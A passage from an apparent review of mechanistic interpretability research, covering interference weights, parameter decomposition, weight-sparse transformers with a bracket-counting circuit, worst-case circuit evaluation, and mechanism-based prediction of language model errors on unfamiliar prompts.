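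These results come from one small model and a handful of wordings. The highest-scoring number is also a crude summary of a long vector, since two vectors that both decode to 10 can differ in ways that affect later computation. The paper also found that the MLP in layer 26 pushed in the same direction for the original and "how many" wordings, so that doesn't explain why only one of them went wrong.

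A more direct test would copy the vector from the "tally" run into the "how many" run. If the wordings share the remaining steps, the answer should stay 10, because the "tally" run also produces 10 from that vector. If the answer became 8, the wordings would differ in something outside the copied vector, such as information at other tokens.

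## Reading mechanisms from the weights

A network applies the same weights to every input, whatever its wording, format or language, so an explanation read directly from the weights would apply to all inputs, including those nobody has tried. But a language model's weight matrices connect neurons and residual-stream coordinates, few of which have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore start by rewriting the weights as connections between features.

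### Virtual weights and interference

A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on another through the network's weights. For features s and t of a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network behind the Dallas graph, Ameisen and colleagues compute it as

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_{s→ℓ}) · e_t

Here d_{s→ℓ} is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t, and e_t is the direction along which t reads. On any prompt, s adds its activation times V_st to the input of t at the same token. V_st does not include what attention heads carry from s to later tokens.

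A model has many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose a network has to copy five features, A to E, through a stream with two dimensions. It gives them five evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart, and reads each feature along the direction in which it writes it. Each virtual weight is then the cosine of the angle between two directions:

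| Virtual weight from A to | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for copying | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

The last four weights in the bottom row are interference weights. They do nothing useful and exist only because the features share too few dimensions. Of the network's 25 virtual weights, 20 are interference weights.

Interference weights often do no damage, but they can when two inputs are active together. Suppose each output subtracts 0.31 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. When only A is active, with strength 1, output A is 0.69 and the other outputs are zero. When A and C are both active, output A receives 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is less than 0.31, so it ends up at zero, and so does output C. Output B receives 0.31 from A and 0.31 from C, so it ends up at 0.31 even though B was not active in the input.

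So the weight from A to B is harmless if A and C never occur together and harmful if they often do. The weights alone don't show how often A and C occur together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to reproduce something they had seen in a real language model. Useful and interference weights overlapped in size in this case, so discarding the small weights would not separate them. They describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

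### Addition from the weights

Ameisen and colleagues found interference in their 18-layer research model. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

Their correction uses co-activation, meaning how often and how strongly two features are active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the virtual weight from source i to target j by a statistic from running the model on text:

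TWERA_ij = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

E is an average over the text, and a_i and a_j are the activations. The fraction is the average activation of the source, weighted by how active the target is. With invented numbers, three sources might compare like this:

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature, never active with the target | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
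| Related feature | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Feature that always switches the target off | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

For the game feature, many more of the top connections made sense after the correction. But TWERA also gave high scores to some extremely small virtual weights, which means much of the ranking came from the text rather than the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably prevents another from activating is never active alongside it and so gets the same score as noise (last row of the table).

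For addition, Ameisen and colleagues used a simpler filter, keeping only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. They did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the remaining connections matched the features' operand plots, the grids that show which sums activate a feature. Features for a particular number feed lookup features such as "6 plus 9", and these feed features for properties of the sum. For example, the features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from both "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". The graph for 36 + 59 could not have shown the input from "7 plus 8".

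This is the general version of the explanation for 36 + 59, and the researchers got it without drawing a graph for every sum, but its generality has limits. The filter depends on the chosen 10,000 prompts, and two features can both pass it without ever being active on the same sum, so some interference may remain. The weights also belong to the transcoder, which may not compute everything as the model does. Virtual weights connect features at the same token, so they omit the step in which attention heads bring the two numbers to the "=" sign.

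Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found the connections hard to understand, with a few exceptions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a set of features for harmful requests got its inputs from features for specific kinds of harm.

Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was the "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt includes only features active on that prompt, so connections from the millions of inactive features are excluded without any statistical correction. An interference weight between two active features correctly stays in the graph, because it affected that run. Part of the appeal of single-prompt explanations is practical, because a transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs, too many to test the effect of each weight on the loss.

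Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights when they ask what a model has learned to do, though they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. In the five-feature network, an input with both A and C would be an adversarial example. If the hypothesis is right, an explanation that leaves out the interference weights will tend to fail on unusual inputs, where a general explanation would be most valuable.

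### Every virtual weight in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a transformer small enough to expand completely, with one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no LayerNorm, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP and added an error term for what the transcoder misses. They then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

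The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits. The direct path from the current token and its position ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. "E" has the highest total logit because all three paths score it fairly highly.

The largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the logits is for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

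They use two measures to find such weights. *Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j, these are

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[ s² p_j (1 − p_j) ]

helpfulness = E[ log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w·1{j comes next} ]

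where s is the activation of the source, p_j is the model's probability for j, and the last bracket is 1 if j really is the next token and 0 otherwise. E is an average over tokens of text. The unit is the nat, the same as for the loss.

Under the formula for effectiveness, a large weight to an unlikely token can have almost no effect. If s is always 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, 400 times as much. The other paths in the model had made "utions" so unlikely that the weight to it from "IN" was only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top few were all plausible upper-case continuations.

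Large weights are sometimes helpful, such as those from one Chinese-text feature to the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, which are the feature's largest. Ranking weights by effectiveness doesn't always remove the interference. A feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

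A weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in repeated blocks of declarations in code, yet its largest positive inputs come from token positions. The position information arriving through attention is almost exactly opposite, so the two add up to a nearly constant amount. The weight from the newline token is small. The feature responds to earlier code tokens through attention, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on those tokens. The researchers reached this explanation because the weights from whitespace and newlines had the most effect.

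### Too many helpful weights

Turner and colleagues tested how many weights an explanation needs by removing the least effective ones and measuring the loss on held-out text. The full model's loss is 3.38, and uniform guessing would give a loss of 8.32.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.07 (which they round to 0.1) |

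Most of the virtual weights can therefore be removed, but those that remain still outnumber the original model's parameters by about 17 to 1. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made the model much worse.

They also measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these help very little. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. These figures come from removing one weight at a time. Removing many together could have quite different effects, just as backup heads behave differently when a main head is missing.

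Turner and colleagues conclude that better pruning scores won't help much and that the problem is the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections with one set of units and few with another. If the model handles tokens partly by language or part of speech, a single connection between two such groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Another option is to train a network with mostly zero weights from the start, which the next section covers.

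The two measures also depend on the dataset, because both are averages over text, in this case English documents and code. Suppose a weight of 1 has a source with activation 1, and the model always gives its target token a probability of 0.2. By the formula, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 nats when the target comes next and lowers it by 0.135 nats when it doesn't, so the weight is helpful if the target comes next more than 13.5% of the time. The same weight would belong to the mechanism in a collection of text where that happens 20% of the time, but count as interference in one where it happens 10% of the time.

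This dependence would remain even if researchers could measure every weight perfectly. "IN" raises the logit of "utions" by a fixed amount on every input. On the training distribution, this connection is noise rather than part of an algorithm, but it would not be noise in text where "utions" regularly followed "IN".

### Describing features without a dataset

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use weights for a more modest purpose, which is to label features. The usual approach is to collect passages that activate a feature and have a language model summarise them, so the label depends on the passages and on the summariser. Their method, WeightLens, needs neither. It works through a transcoder's features from the earliest layer to the latest:

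1. Multiply the feature's reading direction by the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, and its writing direction by the weights that produce the logits. Tokens with unusually high scores become candidates for what activates the feature and what it promotes.
2. Compute the virtual weights from earlier features, and add the tokens that describe the most strongly connected ones to the list of candidates.
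3. Run the model on the candidate input tokens and keep only those that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word.

In step 1, "unusually high" means at least 4 standard deviations above the average for GPT-2, and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The cutoff is based on the assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the rest. Turner and colleagues found helpful weights of every size, so a cutoff will miss some connections that matter. Large weights aren't always meaningful either, since the "utions" weight was the largest from "IN" to any logit and was still interference. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would also pass the cutoff by chance for every feature.

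The check in step 3 protects against interference on the input side, because a token that scores high through interference would usually fail to activate the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't protect the list of promoted tokens, so they make that part of the description optional. For the French word-ending feature in the one-layer model, this list could contain Arabic-script tokens.

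They report that the descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Many features depend on context, however, and they warn that the weights alone can be misleading for these. Their second method, CircuitLens, therefore uses data. It samples 100 passages across a feature's whole range of activation, finds which earlier tokens contributed and through which attention heads, and groups the passages by these contributions. A language model then describes each group.

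### Splitting the weights into parts

Any errors in the transcoder that supplies the features carry over to the virtual weights. Parameter decomposition avoids transcoders by splitting the network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. It searches for a split in which each input needs only a few of the parts. These parts are candidates for the network's mechanisms.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method learns several components, each as large as the whole network, and uses gradients to estimate which ones matter most for each input. Training pushes the few most important components to add up to a network that reproduces the original output on that input, all the components to add up to the original weights, and each component to span as few layers and directions as possible. The method recovered known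 mechanisms in toy models, but storing many full-sized copies of a language model takes too much memory.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, reads along one direction and writes along another. A second network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore left intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed, and the output should stay the same.

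This rule is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes them together could classify both as unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 2, so both are important under the stricter rule.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder still. Random numbers rarely produce the most damaging combination, so its adversarial version also searches for that combination and trains against it. The paper applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the first whole language model to be decomposed in this way. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them. Making more subcomponents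 available did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders tend to split their features into narrower ones as they grow.

With all the subcomponents present, the loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only those that had an importance above zero, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the short explanations still leave out a good deal of what the model can do.

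### Attention, pronouns and emoticons

Parameter decomposition also covers attention, which virtual weights between transcoder features leave out. In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. By multiplying the two together, they saw from the weights that the effect was strongest at short distances and spread over several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. They still had to get the typical sign of each subcomponent's activation from data, because the weights alone don't determine whether the interaction raises or lowers attention.

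Another pair makes verbs such as "is" attend to an earlier "it", often even when that "it" is in an unrelated sentence. A description based on typical examples, such as "detects the phrase 'it is'", would miss those cases.

They also traced single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six subcomponents are enough to give it a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female, and the other two respond to "lost" and promote pronouns. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". By the usual standards this is an excellent circuit, since it is small and readable and works on a second prompt.

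The small circuit fails the harder test, in which Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch the remaining subcomponents partly back on. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They also built a graph to withstand this search, which has 150 subcomponents and keeps the probability at 0.443. The corresponding graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, and the two graphs share 95 at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the small circuit leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions, and that many published circuits probably have the same flaw, because researchers test them with only one setting for everything outside the circuit.

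Knowing what a subcomponent does also makes it possible to edit it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the writing direction of a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model predicted "o" and produced surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix. An adjustment trained on 10 examples disturbed unrelated text more than the hand edit did, but disturbed the surrounding words less. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. They call their example cherry-picked, since few behaviours have such clearly dedicated parts.

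### Adding up explanations of single inputs

The strict test is also meant to let explanations of single inputs combine into a general one. Suppose the subcomponents in set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain it on x₂. If unimportant subcomponents can be present or absent without changing the output, then adding S₂ to S₁ leaves the output on x₁ unchanged, and likewise for adding S₁ to S₂ on x₂, so the union explains both inputs. Repeating this could build up an account of a task, and eventually of the whole model.

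Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately absurd decomposition to show why a weaker test would not be enough. The decomposition has one invented component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as unimportant on all others. A test that runs only the important component would find a perfect match on every training input, even though the decomposition is a lookup table that is useless on new inputs. Turning on other components at the same time reveals the problem, because they interfere with the output.

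Their own decomposition meets the strict requirement only in part. They searched for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents and measured how far the output distribution moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change). The divergence was 0.83 with a 20-step search, 25.3 with 160 steps, and 40.2 with 320 steps. Some combinations therefore severely disrupt the output, and it isn't known whether explanations from this decomposition can be safely added up.

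Complete robustness may not be the right goal either. Even if a decomposition is correct, a long enough search can combine small amounts of interference noise from many unused parts until they change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only as much robustness as the planned uses need, which means deciding which ablations someone might perform and on which inputs.

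## Counting brackets and other tests on unseen inputs

Decomposition methods search a trained network for parts that people can understand. The alternative is to train a network with few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that write Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

The models are transformers much like GPT-2. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and reduced the number over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only one activation in four to be nonzero at the points where components read and write.

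In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of coordinates, so single neurons and coordinates ("channels") tend to have specific meanings. Researchers can then read the circuit from the model's weights without a transcoder, and they have far fewer interference weights to sort out.

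To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they learned an on/off switch for every neuron and channel. A neuron or channel that is switched off is frozen at its average over the general training data, at every token of every prompt. They looked for the smallest set of active neurons and channels that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right completion. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

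The OpenAI team calls the circuits global rather than datapoint-dependent. An attribution graph takes its attention patterns and error terms from one prompt, whereas here each edge is a weight of the model and one set of nodes has to work for all prompts. The average over general code is also a demanding baseline. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Because the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues got better scores with such patching in early experiments, but found the circuits unsatisfying.

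The circuits are still task circuits, because the task's prompts determine which nodes stay switched on. The same nodes may do other work elsewhere. The four components that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the string-closing circuit uses only nine. Some, but not all, of its nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the training data. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also reports that one weight can contribute differently to different circuits.

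### A circuit that counts open brackets

In Python, a simple list ends with "]" and a list inside another list can end with "]]". To choose between them, the model has to know how deeply nested the current position is. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The vector for the token "[" writes to three channels, which therefore mark open brackets.
2. A head in layer 2 adds up these three channels and averages the result over all the tokens so far. It can only average, because it gives every token the same attention score. It writes the average to a single channel, which stands for the nesting depth.
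3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold. By default its attention goes to a fixed "sink" that supplies no information. Only a high value in the depth channel draws attention away from the sink, and the head then raises the logit of "]]".

The drawing of this circuit simplifies it to seven nodes and four edges. Gao and colleagues left out 48 neurons and some attention channels, removed a layer that amplifies the depth signal, and rescaled the signal to compensate. They are "reasonably confident" of the three steps on their task's prompts.

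The weakness is in step 2, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.07 (invented numbers):

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
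| Simple list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

### Inputs that should fool the model

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of misleading input. When they put the comment "Don't get distracted: [" above a simple list, the model closed the list with "]]". As nested lists grew to about 70 elements, the value in the depth channel and the probability of "]]" both fell, until the model got the answer wrong. This second test used the complete model, so the failure isn't an artefact of pruning.

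These results are better evidence than a high faithfulness score on the original task. The three steps implied a particular wrong answer on inputs that weren't used to find them, and the model gave that answer. A rival description, in which the model pairs each closing bracket with its opening one, would have predicted correct answers in both cases. But these are only a few constructed cases, so they don't show how often a stray bracket in real code causes a mistake.

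Gao and colleagues report that the long-list attack also works on dense models of similar capability, and conclude that the weakness doesn't come from sparse training. This is good evidence that sparse and dense models share the failure, but weaker evidence that they share the mechanism behind it. A dense model might also average over brackets, or it might attend poorly to distant ones. Adding unrelated text before a short nested list would help distinguish these explanations, because it lowers the average while keeping the brackets close by.

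Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because of hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units designed for dense blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this scaling limit and the computation required as open problems in 2026. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never reach the capability of the best dense ones.

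### Outputs, errors and interventions

An explanation can make three kinds of prediction about an input that nobody used to find it. For the bracket circuit, they look like this:

| What the explanation predicts | Example |
|---|---|
| The output | The model will close this new nested list with "]]" |
| An error | The model will wrongly close this simple list with "]]", because of a bracket in a comment |
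| The effect of an intervention | If we halve the depth channel on this nested list, the model will switch to "]" |

Success at one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee success at the others. GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on 99.3% of the indirect object prompts of Wang and colleagues, so the description "it picks the right name" predicts 99.3% of its choices. But that description doesn't explain the mechanism and can't predict a single error. An explanation can also predict that an answer will be wrong without predicting what the answer will be. And two descriptions can predict the same output for every input but different effects of interventions, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do.

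### Simplified models on new data

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by plotting only the few directions along which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified network still predicts the original network's output on new kinds of data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types nested up to ten deep, in which the model has to supply the matching closing bracket.

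The first layer computes the nesting depth, and the second uses it to attend to the last bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the model by keeping only the main directions of the vectors from which the second layer computes its attention scores. They found these directions from 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on nesting patterns seen in training. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have predicted errors that the original doesn't make.

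In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a strict rule that attends only to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either less or more general than it is.

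They attribute the first failure to detail that the simplification discards. The main directions separate odd depths from even ones, which is enough for most familiar sequences, but the original model also uses finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reproduces the effect in a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. With only two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it stayed at chance on the hard feature until at least four were kept. The hard feature accounts for less of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation drops it first. Fitting the simplification on more varied data would therefore only partly help.

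The same gap appeared in four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest when the model had to repeat an earlier word, where simplifying one head, probably an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Agreement did not fall on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, possibly because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. These models are small, and each experiment simplified only one part. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

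### The worst inputs

Explanations can also fail on familiar data, and an average can hide these failures if they are rare. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. One is the 2022 circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. Another, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's description (its docstring).

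For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 comparison prompts, which makes a million pairs. They resample-ablated everything outside the circuit with values from the comparison prompt, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
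| Docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the means are high, because the comparison prompts differed from the original prompts in more ways than the original tests allowed. For indirect objects, the place and the object also changed. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice on the grounds that none of the circuit's steps depends on either. When they used the original pairing, the means fell, but the worst indirect object pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

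The prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. The list alone is weak evidence for this because four of the six pairs contain the same sentence about Erica and Justin, but the two researchers also give other evidence. The dataset has only eight possible objects, so other objects could be worse.

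The comparison prompts cause some of the docstring circuit's worst failures. Seven of its ten worst pairs share a comparison prompt that has a parameter called "file", and the circuit tends to answer "file" even though the word isn't in the real prompt. The later-year circuit does much better, and its first choice matches the model's in all ten of its worst cases. Its largest divergences arise when the real prompt allows very few later years and the comparison prompt allows almost all of them.

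An average can't reveal failures like these. Consider two invented circuits that researchers test on 10,000 prompts:

| | Divergence on 9,990 prompts | Divergence on the other 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Circuit B | 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 |

Circuit A is nearly perfect on every prompt, whereas circuit B gives a completely different answer on ten. The mean divergence limits how common such failures are. If no divergence is negative and the mean is 0.02, at most 0.2% of the prompts can have a divergence of 10 or more. But the mean doesn't limit how bad the worst failure is or identify which prompts fail. If all ten failures involve a stray bracket in a comment, they will be far more common for a programmer who often writes such comments.

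A small test can also miss rare failures. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case averages from that sample won't reveal the problem. With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to 5%.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore work out how many prompts are needed to bound a high percentile. They take n random prompts, sort the divergences and pick the one at position (p + ε)n, rounded up. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true p-th percentile is

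P = F((p + ε)n − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution, the probability of at most that many successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. To bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and ε = 0.005, they need 1,049 prompts, and the bound is the sixth-largest divergence. To bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and ε = 0.0005, they need 31,236. Both bounds hold only for prompts from the same distribution, and neither restricts the last 1% or 0.1%. That takes a proof over all inputs, which so far exists only for very small networks.

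Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial search varies the state of everything outside a circuit for a given prompt, so someone still has to choose the prompts.

### Predicting errors from inside the model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when it will be wrong on new kinds of prompt. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including identifying indirect objects and comparing an amount of money with two prices. They changed details of the prompts that should not affect the answer, such as the currency sign, and chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy.

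Their main method, counterfactual simulation, relies on distributed alignment search to find the activations that hold an algorithm's variable. For indirect objects, one variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method then works as follows:

1. Do an interchange intervention that copies the variable from the new prompt into an older prompt of the same task, one that the model is known to answer correctly.
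2. Check whether the output is the name that the variable implies. If the new prompt's variable is "first", it should be the first name in the older prompt.
3. Repeat with other older prompts. The share of matches is the score for the new prompt.

The reasoning is that a model that solved the new prompt in its usual way will have computed the variable properly, so the variable should also work in another context. A low score suggests that the model didn't solve the prompt in its usual way.

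The simplest alternative is to trust the model's own confidence, meaning the probability that it gives to its answer. Another is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise wrong answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Huang and colleagues compared the methods by AUC (0.5 is chance), here for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. These are results on changed prompts:

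| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall with new example questions | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions with a distraction added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
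| Reworded instructions | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes tested, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the last row, its lead is smaller than the standard deviation of its score. On the original prompts, the probe was the best method for the price task, with an AUC of 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. After the change of currency, the probe was hardly better than guessing. It had relied on features that happened to accompany wrong answers on the original prompts, and those features did not indicate that it would fail.

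The advantage was largest where researchers know the algorithm well. On the original versions of the exam questions, which cover many subjects and share little except the multiple-choice format, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence. The way the method compares answers also matters, since a simpler version that looks only at the first few tokens of the output scored 0.624 on the change of currency, no better than the alternatives.

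Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted the model's errors better, but some variables in early layers predicted them poorly despite having strong causal effects. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the scores make detection look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and that the model is right 91% of the time, as with the new currency. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector would flag 72 wrong ones and 182 right ones, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

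Counterfactual simulation also needs the new prompt and the model's activations on it, so it works as a monitor while the model is in use. Gao and colleagues could describe in advance a class of inputs on which their model would fail. Judging whether a model is safe to release requires such predictions, but so far they exist only for simple mechanisms.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, use internal changes in image models to estimate how well a model will do on a whole dataset that has no labels. Such an estimate could help people choose the best model before deployment and monitor its performance afterwards. They argue that existing estimates are often unreliable because they are based only on the model's outputs. To study model choice, they used 11 groups of images that differ in artistic style, source hospital or geographic location. According to Paper Notes' summary of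 *Inside-Out*, their monitoring score measures how far a model's circuit shifts on the new data, and its correlation with real performance is on average 34.1% better than that of earlier estimates. Such a score can show that accuracy has dropped, but it can't identify the images on which it dropped.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, also compare a network's internal decision process on training and test data. However, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that circuit-based methods often struggle to predict failures in real use. It proposes measuring properties of the whole network instead, much as doctors use biomarkers without tracing every step of a disease. The results of Huang and colleagues only partly address this criticism, since their method did best on tasks whose algorithm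 was already known.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is one of the Negative Name Movers in the indirect object circuit. Judged on that task alone, the head seems only to make the model worse. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a rule that is meant to hold on text in general. If earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. In the prompt about John and Mary, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it.

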